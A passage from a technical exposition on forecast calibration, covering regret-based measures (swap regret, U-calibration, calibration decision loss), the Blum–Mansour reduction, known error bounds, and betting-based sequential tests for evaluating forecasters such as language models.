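A frozen model can also fail even when its forecasts are correct given its information, because Dawid's theorem assumes that the forecaster sees earlier outcomes before making later forecasts. Suppose there is an even chance of a recession, and a hundred companies will each cut jobs with probability 0.9 if it comes and 0.1 if it doesn't. A model whose information ends before it is clear whether a recession is coming should forecast 0.5 for every company. About 90 or about 10 of them will then cut jobs, and the ECE will be about 0.4 either way. A forecaster who saw the outcomes one at a time would soon work out whether there was a recession and adjust.

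A developer can give a model feedback by retraining it on resolved questions or by putting its past forecasts and their outcomes in the prompt. Only testing can show whether a given model would use such a record to hedge, but the system around it could do so in any case. A short program between the model and the evaluator could discard the model's answers and run the hedging algorithm, which would produce forecasts that are calibrated in the long run. It could instead keep the answers and correct them by calibeating, and the corrected forecasts would score at least as well as the model's own, apart from a small loss while the program learns. An evaluator would need the model's original answers as well as the corrected ones to find out what the model itself contributes.

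A program that hedges against the worst case needs 27,000 forecasts before the bound of $1.5\,T^{-1/3}$ guarantees an ECE of at most 0.05. Ordinary questions are not chosen by an adversary, so a program that always forecasts the share of Yes outcomes so far would usually need far fewer. If the questions are independent and the rate of Yes outcomes is stable, the standard error of that share is at most 0.025 after 400 questions.

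An evaluator can block both strategies by withholding all outcomes until the last forecast has been made. But a truthful forecaster then loses the protection of Dawid's theorem, because a single surprise such as the recession can spoil many forecasts at once.

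## Calibration error as regret over decisions

Miscalibrated forecasts can lead people to make bad decisions, such as overpaying for a bet. One way to measure the harm is *regret*, which is how much better someone would have done by following a different rule. Foster and Vohra (1997) connected regret to calibration in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*. They studied two players who repeatedly play a game, each making calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and playing the best reply. In the long run, their play settles into *correlated equilibria*, patterns of joint play in which neither player could gain by consistently replacing one move with another. They also showed that for each such equilibrium, some calibrated forecasting rule leads to it.

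The same reasoning applies to a user who faces the weather or an election instead of an opponent. It gives calibration error a meaning in terms of payoffs and has led to better forecasting algorithms.

### External regret and swap regret

Suppose a user takes action $a_t$ in round t and receives a payoff $u(a_t,y_t)$ that depends on the action and the outcome. *External regret* compares the user's total payoff with that of the best single action:

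$$\mathrm{ExtReg}=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(a,y_t)-u(a_t,y_t)\bigr].$$

*Swap regret* allows a more flexible change. A swap rule σ names a replacement for each action, and the user applies it wherever that action occurred:

$$\mathrm{SwapReg}=\max_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(\sigma(a_t),y_t)-u(a_t,y_t)\bigr].$$

*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (2026) notes that external regret is the special case of swap regret in which σ replaces every action with the same one. Swap regret is therefore at least as large as external regret, and it is never negative because σ may leave every action unchanged.

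Neither formula contains an event rate. A user who trusts the forecasts takes whichever action would be best if the forecast were the true probability, so the forecasts determine the actions. Anyone with the record of forecasts and outcomes can therefore compute both regrets for any payoffs.

External regret and swap regret can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster says 0.4 for fifty events, of which 30 occur, and 0.6 for another fifty, of which 20 occur. A user bets on every forecast, paying 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if the bet wins. The user trusts the forecasts, so they bet against the events given 0.4 and on those given 0.6, and win only 40 of the 100 bets, for a net loss of 10. Always betting that the event will occur would have won 50 bets and broken even, so the external regret is 10. Reversing every bet would have won 60 and gained 10, so the swap regret is 20. Swap regret is larger because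 the forecasts separate more likely events from less likely ones, but in the wrong order, and making the same bet on every event can't exploit that information.

A user who trusts perfectly calibrated forecasts has no swap regret, whatever the payoffs. Of the events forecast at probability p, a fraction p occur, so each action would have earned the average payoff the user expected from it. The user chose the action with the highest expected payoff, so switching to another would not have earned more. The converse also holds: if no user who trusts the forecasts has swap regret under any payoffs, the forecasts are calibrated. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) credit this equivalence to Foster and Vohra and treat it as the definition of calibration from a decision maker's point of view.

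### Squared error and swap regret

To prove the converse, it is enough to find one user whose swap regret is positive whenever the forecasts are miscalibrated. One such user announces a number, and their loss is the squared difference between that number and the outcome. This user announces the forecast itself, so their swap regret is the most their loss could have been reduced by replacing each forecast value with another.

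Take the $n_p$ events with forecast p, of which a share $\bar y_p$ occurred. Announcing a number s for all of them would have produced a total squared error of

$$n_p\,(s-\bar y_p)^2+n_p\,\bar y_p(1-\bar y_p).$$

The best replacement is $s=\bar y_p$, which leaves only the second term. Announcing p itself costs $n_p(p-\bar y_p)^2$ more. Adding up over all forecast values gives

$$\mathrm{SwapReg}=\sum_p n_p\,(\bar y_p-p)^2.$$

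The right-hand side is T times the miscalibration part of the Brier score, and it is zero only if every forecast value matches the observed frequency of the event when that value was forecast. Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* to turn algorithms with low swap regret into calibrated forecasters.

Suppose a forecaster says 0.7 a hundred times and 60 of the events occur. The total squared error is 25. Announcing 0.6 instead would have reduced it to 24, so the swap regret is 1.0, which equals $100\times(0.6-0.7)^2$.

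Suppose a user can buy a ticket on each of these events for 0.65, and the ticket pays 1 if the event occurs. The user trusts the forecast of 0.7 and buys all hundred tickets, paying 65 and collecting 60. Swapping "buy" for "don't buy" would have saved 5. Trusting the forecast would have led to the right decision at a price of 0.55, where the user buys, or 0.75, where the user refuses. Only users who face a price between 0.6 and 0.7 lose anything, and their loss rises from zero at 0.6 to almost 10 just below 0.7.

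The common measures of miscalibration combine these losses in different ways. In the example, the total calibration error, T times the ECE, is 10, which is the loss at the worst price. If the record contains several forecast values, the total calibration error adds up the loss for each value at its own worst price, although no user faces all those prices at once. Squared calibration error is twice the average loss over all prices from 0 to 1. In the example, the loss plotted against price forms a triangle of width 0.1 and height 10, so the average loss is 0.5 and the squared calibration error is 1.0.

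Other proper scoring rules lead to other measures. Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, use the logarithmic score, which charges $-\ln p$ if the event occurs and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. The swap regret is then

$$\sum_p n_p\left[\bar y_p\ln\frac{\bar y_p}{p}+(1-\bar y_p)\ln\frac{1-\bar y_p}{1-p}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so Luo and colleagues call the total *KL calibration error*. It is never smaller than squared calibration error, and it is much larger when mistaken forecasts are near 0 or 1. For a hundred forecasts of 0.7 where the event occurs 60 times, it is about 2.3. For a hundred forecasts of 0.01 where the event occurs 5 times, squared calibration error is only 0.16 but KL calibration error is about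 4.1. An insurer who set premiums from those forecasts would collect a fifth of what the claims cost, so KL calibration error may be the better guide for rare events.

### The Blum–Mansour reduction

Low external regret is relatively easy to achieve. One standard method, Hedge, gives every action a weight, lowers the weights of actions that do badly, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. With n actions, its external regret after T rounds is of order $\sqrt{T\log n}$, even if an adversary chooses the payoffs.

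Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, showed how to convert any such method into one with low swap regret. The learner runs n copies of the method, one for each action. Copy i has the job of deciding what to do on the occasions when the learner would otherwise play action i. In each round:

1. Each copy i recommends a probability distribution over the n actions.
2. The learner looks for probabilities $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that the recommendations leave unchanged. If it picked action i with probability $x_i$ and then followed copy i's recommendation, it would end up playing each action with the same probabilities $x_1,\dots,x_n$.
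3. The learner draws its action from these probabilities.
4. After seeing the loss of every action, the learner charges copy i for the expected loss of its recommendation, multiplied by $x_i$.

Suppose the actions are to buy a ticket or refuse it. The copy for "buy" assigns probability 0.9 to buying, and the copy for "refuse" assigns it 0.3. The learner should then buy with probability 0.75, because $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.3=0.75$. Such probabilities always exist and form the *stationary distribution* of a Markov chain, a process that moves randomly between the actions with the probabilities the copies assign.

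Because following the recommendations reproduces the learner's own probabilities, the charges to all the copies add up to the learner's expected loss. Now take any swap rule σ. Copy i has low external regret, so its total charge is not much higher than if it had always recommended σ(i). If every copy had done that, the charges would have added up to the loss after swapping. Writing $\ell_t(i)$ for the loss of action i in round t and $R_i$ for the external regret of copy i, we get

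$$\sum_{t}\sum_i x_{t,i}\,\ell_t(i)-\sum_{t}\sum_i x_{t,i}\,\ell_t(\sigma(i))\;\le\;\sum_i R_i.$$

The left side is the expected gain from swapping, so the swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' external regrets. Lecture notes from MIT give the general argument, in which an algorithm learns a transformation of actions and the learner plays a fixed point of that transformation.

The drawback is that regret grows faster with the number of actions. If the learner plays all n actions equally often, each copy effectively handles T/n rounds and has a regret of about $\sqrt{T/n}$. The total regret of the n copies is then about $\sqrt{nT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

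To use the reduction for forecasting, let the actions be m evenly spaced probabilities and the loss be squared error. Treating them as m unrelated actions wastes information, because 0.70 and 0.71 have nearly the same loss. Fishelson and colleagues instead let each copy choose any number between 0 and 1 and then round it randomly to one of the two neighbouring grid points, so that the average is unchanged. For squared error, a copy that chooses numbers in this way can keep its external regret to order $\log T$. The random rounding adds at most $1/(4m^2)$ to the expected loss in each round. The total is of order

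$$m\log T+\frac{T}{m^2},$$

and with $m=T^{1/3}$ it is about $T^{1/3}$, apart from the logarithm.

Fishelson and colleagues measure the error using the algorithm's probability of choosing each forecast, not the forecasts it drew. Luo and colleagues proved a bound of about $T^{1/3}$ on the squared calibration error of the drawn forecasts and extended it to KL calibration. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total calibration error is at most the square root of the product of $T$ and the squared calibration error. A squared error of $T^{1/3}$ therefore implies a total error of at most $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as in the minimax proof and the hedging algorithm.

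Fishelson and colleagues also consider forecasters who may only publish multiples of some step ε, such as 5%. To avoid penalizing forecasters for this restriction, they round the observed frequency to the nearest multiple before comparing it with the forecast, so a forecast of 70% with a frequency of 68% counts as perfect. Over $T$ forecasts, their algorithm's total squared error is roughly the larger of $T^{1/3}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$. With a step of 5% and 10,000 forecasts, both are close to 22 if we ignore constants and logarithms.

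### Forecasts for users with unknown payoffs

A user who knows their own payoffs can run the Blum–Mansour algorithm and ignore all forecasts. Public forecasts are still useful because one forecaster can serve many users without knowing their payoffs. Researchers have asked how well such a forecaster can serve all of them at once.

Forecasts with a better Brier score can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a forecaster says 0.2 for fifty events, of which 15 occur, and 0.7 for another fifty, of which 35 occur. The total squared error is 21.5, compared with 25 for a constant forecast of 0.5. But a user who trusts the forecaster, and can buy tickets at 0.25 that pay 1 if the event occurs, buys only on the events given 0.7 and gains 22.5. With the constant forecast, the same user would have bought every ticket and gained 25.

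In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider every proper scoring rule with bounded values. For each rule, they compare the forecaster's total score with the score from always forecasting the overall frequency of the event. The *U-calibration error* is the largest shortfall across all the rules. It covers every user who has bounded payoffs and acts as if the forecasts were true, because such a user's loss is a proper scoring rule. Acting on a false forecast can't give the user a better expected result than acting on the true probability. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the U-calibration error is low if and only if all such users have low external regret, meaning that they do little worse than if they had always taken the best single action. They also show that checking only the scoring rules for choices between two actions, such as buying or refusing a ticket,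 gives the U-calibration error to within a factor of two.

Their algorithm keeps the U-calibration error to order $\sqrt T$. For events with K possible outcomes, they prove a slightly weaker guarantee. Each user's expected regret is at most of order $K\sqrt T$, but the regret of whichever user ends up with the most may be higher. They also show that forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error for all the outcomes together. For example, a forecaster of a three-way election could be calibrated for each candidate and still mislead someone whose payoff depends on which of the three wins.

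A forecaster can have zero U-calibration error without being calibrated. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who says 0.25 for events that never occur and 0.75 for an equal number that always do. The ECE is 0.25, but the U-calibration error is zero because no user would have done better with a constant forecast of 0.5. A user offered tickets at 0.8 that pay 1 if the event occurs would refuse them all and miss a sure gain of 0.2 on half the events. External regret does not include this missed gain because it compares the user only with someone who takes the same action every time, and buying every ticket would have lost money.

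Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, sought to guarantee low swap regret for every user without full calibration. For yes-or-no events, the forecasts that lead a user to a given action always form an interval. For example, a user offered tickets at 0.65 buys whenever the forecast is above 0.65. If the average forecast within every interval matches how often the event occurred, then on the rounds where the user bought, each alternative's average payoff is what the forecasts implied, so no swap would have helped. Errors at 0.70 and 0.71 may cancel within an interval, whereas the ECE counts them separately.

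An algorithm can control the errors on all these intervals at once, because the error bound grows only with the logarithm of their number. Roth and Shi obtain swap regret of order $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, for every trusting user with a fixed number of actions. If the forecast has two numbers, such as tomorrow's rainfall and temperature, the bound is about $T^{5/8}$. With more than two, they obtain about $T^{2/3}$, but only for users who have a limited number of actions and respond smoothly, so that a small change in the forecast changes the probability of each action only slightly. The running time of their algorithms grows exponentially with the number of quantities forecast.

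Hu and Wu removed the dependence on the number of actions for yes-or-no events. They ask how much more a trusting user would have earned if someone had first replaced each forecast with the observed frequency of the event when that forecast was given. The *Calibration Decision Loss*, or CDL, is the largest such gain per forecast over all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. In a particular task, this gain can exceed the user's swap regret, because two forecast values that led to the same action can lead to different actions after the replacement. Over all tasks, though, the largest gain equals the largest swap regret, because any task can be altered very slightly so that each forecast value has its own best action. Bairaktari and colleagues therefore define CDL as the largest swap regret of any trusting user.

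CDL is zero only for a perfectly calibrated record, and Hu and Wu prove that

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2\;\le\;\mathrm{CDL}\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{ECE}.$$

Decision regret can be far below the ECE because most small errors do not change a given user's decision. Suppose a forecaster uses ten values, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a hundred times each, and events occur 0.05 less often than forecast at every value. The ECE is 0.05. A user who can buy tickets for 0.64 that pay 1 if the event occurs makes a mistake only on the events given 0.65, of which 60% occur, and loses 4 in total. The total loss is at most 5 at any ticket price, or 0.005 per forecast, which is a tenth of the ECE.

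Hu and Wu's algorithm keeps the expected CDL to order $\log T/\sqrt T$. Roth and Shi's algorithm keeps swap regret per forecast to order $|A|\sqrt{\log T/T}$ for a user with $|A|$ actions. Ignoring constants, Hu and Wu's bound at 10,000 forecasts is better for users with more than about three actions.

### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound is what some forecasting algorithm can guarantee against every adversary, and a lower bound is what no algorithm can improve on. The simplest lower bound comes from fair coin tosses. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 40, and no forecast can prevent this. A user who bets at even odds will therefore have an expected external regret of about 40 against the side that won more often. The deviation grows with $\sqrt T$, so no algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order to every user. The same deviation gives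 a constant forecast of 0.5 a total calibration error of about 40, but a squared calibration error of only 1/4 on average, however many tosses there are. The coin-toss argument therefore does not rule out the $T^{1/3}$ bound on squared error.

For more than two decades, the best known bounds on total calibration error were Foster and Vohra's upper bound of $T^{2/3}$ and the lower bound of $\sqrt T$ from coin tosses. In 2021, Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the lower bound to $T^{0.528}$ by studying a simple board game. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) used a variant of the game to reduce the upper bound.

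The board is a row of cells, each representing a narrow range of probabilities. One player, the pointer, chooses an empty cell, as an adversary would choose the probability of the next event. The other player, the labeler, places a plus or a minus there. A plus means that a nearby forecast is too low, and a minus means that it is too high. The labeler may also erase plus signs to the right of the chosen cell and minus signs to its left. Erasing represents reusing an old forecast to correct its record. For example, if events have occurred more than 60% of the time after forecasts of 0.6, and the next event has a probability of 0.5, forecasting 0.6 again will reduce the excess on average. The pointer wants as many signs as possible to remain at the end, because each represents an error that the forecaster has not corrected.

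Dagan and colleagues found a strategy for the labeler that leaves at most order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ signs after n rounds on n cells, for some small positive ε, and showed that this implies a calibration error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$. When the pointer has chosen cells in both halves of the board, many signs have disappeared. The labeler can exploit this by favouring the kind of sign it has just erased.

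They did not work out a value for ε. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* simplifies the strategy and uses fewer boards, which gives an exponent of 0.66294. For a million forecasts, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $T^{0.66294}$ is about 9,500, if the constants are equal. The improvement matters for theory but would make little difference to a forecaster. The proof also relies on the minimax theorem, so it provides no efficient algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* provides one, but its running time grows as $T^{7/2}\log T$, which is more than $10^{14}$ steps for 10,000 forecasts.

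The table gives totals over T forecasts and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, except in the last row.

| Measure | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Total calibration error (T × ECE), early results | $T^{2/3}$ (Foster and Vohra, 1998) | $T^{0.528}$ (Qiao and Valiant, 2021) |
| Total calibration error, 2024 | $T^{2/3-\varepsilon}$, ε unspecified (Dagan and colleagues) | $T^{0.54389}$ (Dagan and colleagues) |
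| Total calibration error, 2026 | $T^{0.66294}$ (*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*) | No change |
| U-calibration error | $\sqrt T$ (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) | $\sqrt T$ (coin tosses) |
| T × CDL | $\sqrt T$ (Hu and Wu, 2024) | $\sqrt T$ (coin tosses) |
| Squared calibration error | $T^{1/3}$ (Fishelson and colleagues, 2025; for drawn forecasts, Luo and colleagues, 2025) | Not settled by coin tosses |
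| KL calibration error | $T^{1/3}$ (Luo and colleagues, 2025) | Not settled by coin tosses |
| Swap regret for convex losses | $\sqrt T$ (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) | $\sqrt T$ (coin tosses) |
| Rounds needed for an error of ε per forecast, with d outcomes | $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ (Binghui Peng, 2025) | Exponential in a power of 1/ε, for large d (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues) |

The row on convex losses concerns forecasts of quantities as well as events. A loss is convex if the average loss of two forecasts is never below the loss of their average. Squared error and absolute error, $|p-y|$, are both convex, and a forecaster minimizes expected absolute error by reporting the median. In *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026) lowered the swap regret from about $T^{2/3}$ to about $\sqrt T$ for convex losses that change no faster than the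 forecast. This gives the first bound of this order for median calibration, which requires that, across the times a given value is forecast, about half the outcomes lie on each side of it.

Simply choosing the best grid point given what is known about the next outcome does not achieve $\sqrt T$ regret on any fixed grid. If the outcome is always the same number, the grid must have about $\sqrt T$ points, or rounding alone produces too much regret. If the outcome is about equally likely to be either of two distant numbers, chance adds regret at each grid point separately, for a total of about $\sqrt{mT}$ with $m$ points, so the grid must have very few. Hu and colleagues use several grids at once and choose a fine one when the next outcome is nearly certain and a coarse one when it is widely spread.

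Calibration is much harder for events with many possible outcomes. If a question has d possible answers, a forecast is a list of d probabilities, and full calibration requires that whenever the forecaster gives a particular list, the answers occur in those proportions. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with d, and so does the number of rounds Foster and Vohra's method needs. Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, credit Peng with the first algorithm that avoids this exponential growth. For any fixed error ε, the number of rounds it needs grows only as a power of d.

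Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues obtain nearly the same bound from swap regret. They build on the reduction in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023), which, unlike Blum and Mansour's, does not require a finite number of actions. Their forecaster runs a tree of simpler forecasters, each of which reports the average outcome over some stretch of the past, and picks one of these averages at random. For $d$ possible answers and an error of $\varepsilon$, it needs about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ rounds, ignoring constants and a logarithm in the exponent. With 100 possible answers and an error of 0.1, that would be $10^{200}$ rounds.

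They also prove that some exponential cost is unavoidable. An adversary can force an error of ε for as long as T is at most

$$\exp\!\left(c\,\min\{d^{1/14},\,\varepsilon^{-1/6}\}\right)$$

for some small constant c. This rules out an efficient method as ε shrinks and d grows, but it has little force at ordinary accuracies. Even if c were 1 and d were enormous, an error of 0.001 would require only about 24 rounds. Between 24 and $10^{200}$, the bounds give little idea of how many forecasts a real evaluation would need.

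### From algorithms to a model under test

These upper bounds hold for particular randomized algorithms that learn from each outcome, so they do not apply to a language model that forecasts in some other way. Finding out how that model's users would have fared requires its own record of forecasts and outcomes.

The bounds can still serve as a benchmark for that record. For 1,000 forecasts, the hedging algorithm has an expected ECE of at most 0.15. If a model has an ECE of 0.20 on 1,000 questions whose answers arrived one at a time, the algorithm would have been expected to have a lower ECE.

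Given the lower bounds, we should not expect a perfect record even from an informed forecaster. Dagan and colleagues prove their bound with an *oblivious* adversary, which chooses outcomes without looking at the forecasts. Such an adversary is a random process, and the bound applies to every forecaster, including one who knows exactly how the process works. On some sequences of events, no forecaster can expect a total calibration error much below $T^{0.544}$.

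Regret computed from a record is exact for the events in that record, but what users would lose on new events has to be estimated. Bairaktari and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a high CDL on a finite sample of any size.

Low swap regret, like low ECE, does not make forecasts valuable, because it compares what users earned only with what they could have earned by reinterpreting the same forecasts. Suppose seven of ten events occur and, for each event, users can pay 0.65 for a ticket that pays 1 if it occurs. Users would have zero swap regret with either of two forecasters. One says 0.7 every time, so users buy all ten tickets and gain 0.5. The other says 1 for the seven events that occur and 0 for the rest, so users buy only those seven tickets and gain 2.45.

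## Tests that stay valid as forecasts keep arriving

People who rely on a language model's daily forecasts will want to check its calibration repeatedly as outcomes arrive. Ordinary significance tests hold the risk of rejecting a calibrated forecaster at 5% only if the evaluator decides in advance how many outcomes to collect and then tests once.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common choice for yes-or-no events, has this limitation. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten, and compares the number of events that occurred in each bin with the number the forecasts implied. If bin k holds $n_k$ forecasts that add up to $s_k$, and $o_k$ of the events occurred, the test statistic is

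$$C=\sum_k\left[\frac{(o_k-s_k)^2}{s_k}+\frac{(o_k-s_k)^2}{n_k-s_k}\right].$$

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.7, and 60 of them occur. All the forecasts fall in one bin, so C is 100/70 + 100/30, or about 4.76. This exceeds 3.84, the cut-off for one bin at the 5% level, so the test rejects calibration.

If the forecaster is calibrated and the evaluator repeats the test after every hundred outcomes, stopping at the first rejection, the chance of a false rejection is about 19% by the tenth check. As checks continue, that chance approaches 100%, because the gap between occurrences and forecasts, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed cut-off by chance.

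### Betting against the forecaster

Since 2021, statisticians have developed calibration tests that an evaluator can check after every outcome. The evaluator places imaginary bets against the forecasts and rejects calibration after winning enough. The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that for every round t,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y_t \mid p_1,\dots,p_t,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\right]=p_t.$$

The hypothesis is that, given the past and the current forecast, the outcome's expected value equals the forecast. Henzi, Puke and Dimitriadis (2023), in *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, give this as the sequential counterpart of the usual Hosmer–Lemeshow hypothesis. It does not require the events to be independent.

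The evaluator starts with a wealth of $W_0=1$ and chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ before each outcome. Wealth then changes to

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\left[1+\lambda_t\,(y_t-p_t)\right].$$

A positive stake is a bet that the forecast is too low, and a negative stake that it is too high. The stake may depend on the current forecast and everything earlier, but not on $y_t$. It must lie between $-1/(1-p_t)$ and $1/p_t$ so that wealth never falls below zero.

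If the null hypothesis is true, no way of choosing the stakes gives an expected profit. Given the past and the current forecast, $W_{t-1}$ and $\lambda_t$ are already fixed, so the expected value of $W_t$ is

$$W_{t-1}\left[1+\lambda_t\,(\mathbb{E}[y_t\mid\text{past},p_t]-p_t)\right]=W_{t-1}.$$

Wealth is therefore a martingale, like the running sum of errors in Dawid's theorem. Statisticians call it a *test martingale* because it also starts at 1 and is never negative. Its value at any time is an *e-value*, a non-negative statistic whose expectation is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, so a large e-value is evidence against calibration.

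*Ville's inequality*, which dates from 1939, limits how often a calibrated forecaster can lose badly. Suppose the evaluator stops betting as soon as wealth reaches 20. Expected wealth after T rounds is still 1, because a stake of zero is also a fair bet. On every record where wealth has reached 20, the evaluator still holds at least 20. The probability of such a record can therefore be at most 1/20, or expected wealth would exceed 1. This holds for every T, so for any significance level α,

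$$P\left(W_t\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha.$$

An evaluator who rejects calibration when wealth first reaches 20 will therefore reject a calibrated forecaster at most 5% of the time, however often they check. They can also extend an inconclusive test. If wealth is 8 after 200 outcomes, the next bet starts from 8.

### A forecast of 0.7 for events that happen 60% of the time

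A stake is easier to interpret as a rival forecast. If the evaluator believes the event has probability q, they can set

$$\lambda=\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}.$$

The bet then multiplies wealth by $q/p$ if the event occurs and by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ if it does not. A single wrong forecast of 0 or 1 can decide the test, because any bet against it pays an infinite amount.

Suppose a forecaster always says 0.7, events really happen 60% of the time, and the evaluator bets at 0.6. Each occurrence multiplies wealth by 6/7, and each non-occurrence multiplies it by 4/3. The logarithm of wealth grows on average by

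$$0.6\ln\tfrac{6}{7}+0.4\ln\tfrac{4}{3}\approx 0.0226$$

per round. To reach 20, log wealth must rise to $\ln 20\approx 3.00$, which takes about 133 outcomes at the average rate. Individual records vary widely, and some would cross after 50 outcomes or only after 300.

If the events actually happen 70% of the time, the same bets reduce log wealth by about 0.0216 per round on average. Wealth usually shrinks towards zero, but its expected value stays at 1 because it grows very large in a few records.

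A test that allows checking at any time can need more data to reject calibration than a test planned for a fixed sample size. If exactly 60 of the first hundred events occur, wealth is only about 9.6, so the evaluator must continue. A single Hosmer–Lemeshow test planned for that point would have rejected calibration.

Average growth also depends on the stake. Betting at 0.65 instead of 0.6 reduces it to about 0.0172. Betting at 0.5 reduces it to 0.0024, because the losses from an oversized bet nearly cancel the gains. If events happen 80% of the time, bets at 0.6 lose money, even though a forecast of 0.7 is as far from 0.8 as it is from 0.6.

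### Learning the stakes

The evaluator does not know the true frequency and has to estimate it from earlier outcomes. One simple rule is to use $(r+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ as the probability for the next bet when the event has occurred in $r$ of $n$ rounds. The added half keeps the evaluator from risking everything on any of the first few bets.

Because the evaluator has to learn which frequency to bet at, they end up with less log wealth than someone who had bet at the best fixed frequency from the start. This difference is called regret, and for this rule it is at most $\tfrac12\ln n+\ln 2$ after n rounds. If 60% of the events have occurred after n rounds, the best fixed bet has gained $0.0226n$ in log wealth, so the evaluator's wealth is sure to have passed 20 after about 290 outcomes.

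The same reasoning works for other learning rules. If the best bet gains a fixed amount per round and regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the evaluator's wealth grows without limit. Learning rules with low regret therefore give tests with *power*, the ability to reject miscalibrated forecasts.

When the forecaster uses several values, the evaluator can keep a separate running frequency for each, as in calibeating. But each additional frequency requires more data to learn, and most values may occur only a few times. Henzi and colleagues instead use *isotonic regression*, which estimates how often events occur at each forecast level, assuming that the frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

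They prove that an ideal version of this test has power against essentially every kind of miscalibration, even when the assumption that event rates never decrease as forecasts rise is false. Suppose events given 0.4 happen 60% of the time and events given 0.6 happen 40% of the time. The best non-decreasing estimate is a constant 0.5. Betting at 0.5 still increases the evaluator's log wealth by about 0.061 per round, compared with 0.081 for bets at the true frequencies.

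The ideal test averages the results from every possible ordering of the data, which is impractical for more than a few forecasts. In practice, the evaluator fits the regression to a random half of the record, bets on the other half and averages the final wealth over many such splits. An average of e-values is itself an e-value, so the result is still valid. Choosing the most profitable split would not be valid, because the evaluator would be choosing a bet after seeing its result.

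In simulations with calibrated forecasts, the practical version rejected at most 1% of the time at the 5% level, while the ordinary Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected between 4.5% and 6.2% of the time. The practical version was also less likely than the ordinary test to reject miscalibrated forecasts. Henzi and colleagues conclude that in samples of more than 2,000 it reliably detects slight miscalibration of the type they simulated.

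They also applied both tests to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan in 2005, setting aside 6,000 of the 30,000 customers for testing. A standard logistic model produced an e-value of $7\times10^{28}$. After recalibration with isotonic regression, the e-value was 20.04, just enough to reject calibration at the 5% level. Averaging the recalibration over 100 resampled datasets lowered it to 6.14.

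The Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value for the recalibrated predictions without averaging ranged from almost 0 to 0.91 across 80 reasonable ways of choosing the bins. A researcher could have reached almost any conclusion by choosing the bins after seeing the data. The e-value also varied with the random splits, but it stayed mostly between 16 and 27 when the test averaged over 10,000 splits.

The Taiwan study used a fixed sample. Its betting formula remains valid when outcomes arrive in order, but Henzi and colleagues leave proving its power in that setting to future work.

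### Questions that resolve late

Many forecasting questions stay open for months, so a forecaster makes new forecasts before the old ones resolve. The evaluator must set each stake using only what was known when the forecast was made. Otherwise, someone who bets in March against a January forecast could beat even a perfect forecaster by using February's news.

Multiplying the results of overlapping bets can also lead to false rejections. Suppose a forecaster truthfully gives a candidate's party a 0.5 chance in each of ten districts, and all ten will go the same way. The evaluator bets at 0.75 on each, which multiplies wealth by 1.5 if the party wins and by 0.5 if it loses. Half the time, all ten bets win and their product is about 58, so the evaluator rejects a truthful forecaster. Averaging the ten results instead gives 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, which has the correct expected value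 of 1.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, combine multiplication and averaging. If each outcome arrives h rounds after its forecast, they divide the forecasts into h interleaved sequences. For monthly forecasts made three months ahead, one sequence contains January, April, July and October. Each forecast in a sequence resolves by the time the next is made, so the evaluator can multiply results within each sequence and then average the wealth of the three sequences. With forecasts of 0.7 and a true frequency of 0.6, the average wealth reaches 20 after about 400 outcomes if wealth grows at its average rate, because each sequence accumulates evidence from only a third of the outcomes.

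The resulting average is a valid e-value at any date fixed in advance, but an evaluator who monitors it continuously and chooses when to stop needs a further correction. News may show that some pending bets are about to lose, and stopping just before they do would leave wealth artificially high. One solution is to wait for the next h − 1 outcomes after deciding to stop, and include them before reading the result.

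Arnold and colleagues also give a rule that permits immediate rejection. The evaluator averages the highest wealth each sequence has reached so far and rejects once this average is at least $e\ln h/\alpha$, where $e$ is about 2.718. At the 5% level, the threshold is about 60 for a horizon of $h = 3$ rounds and 135 for $h = 12$.

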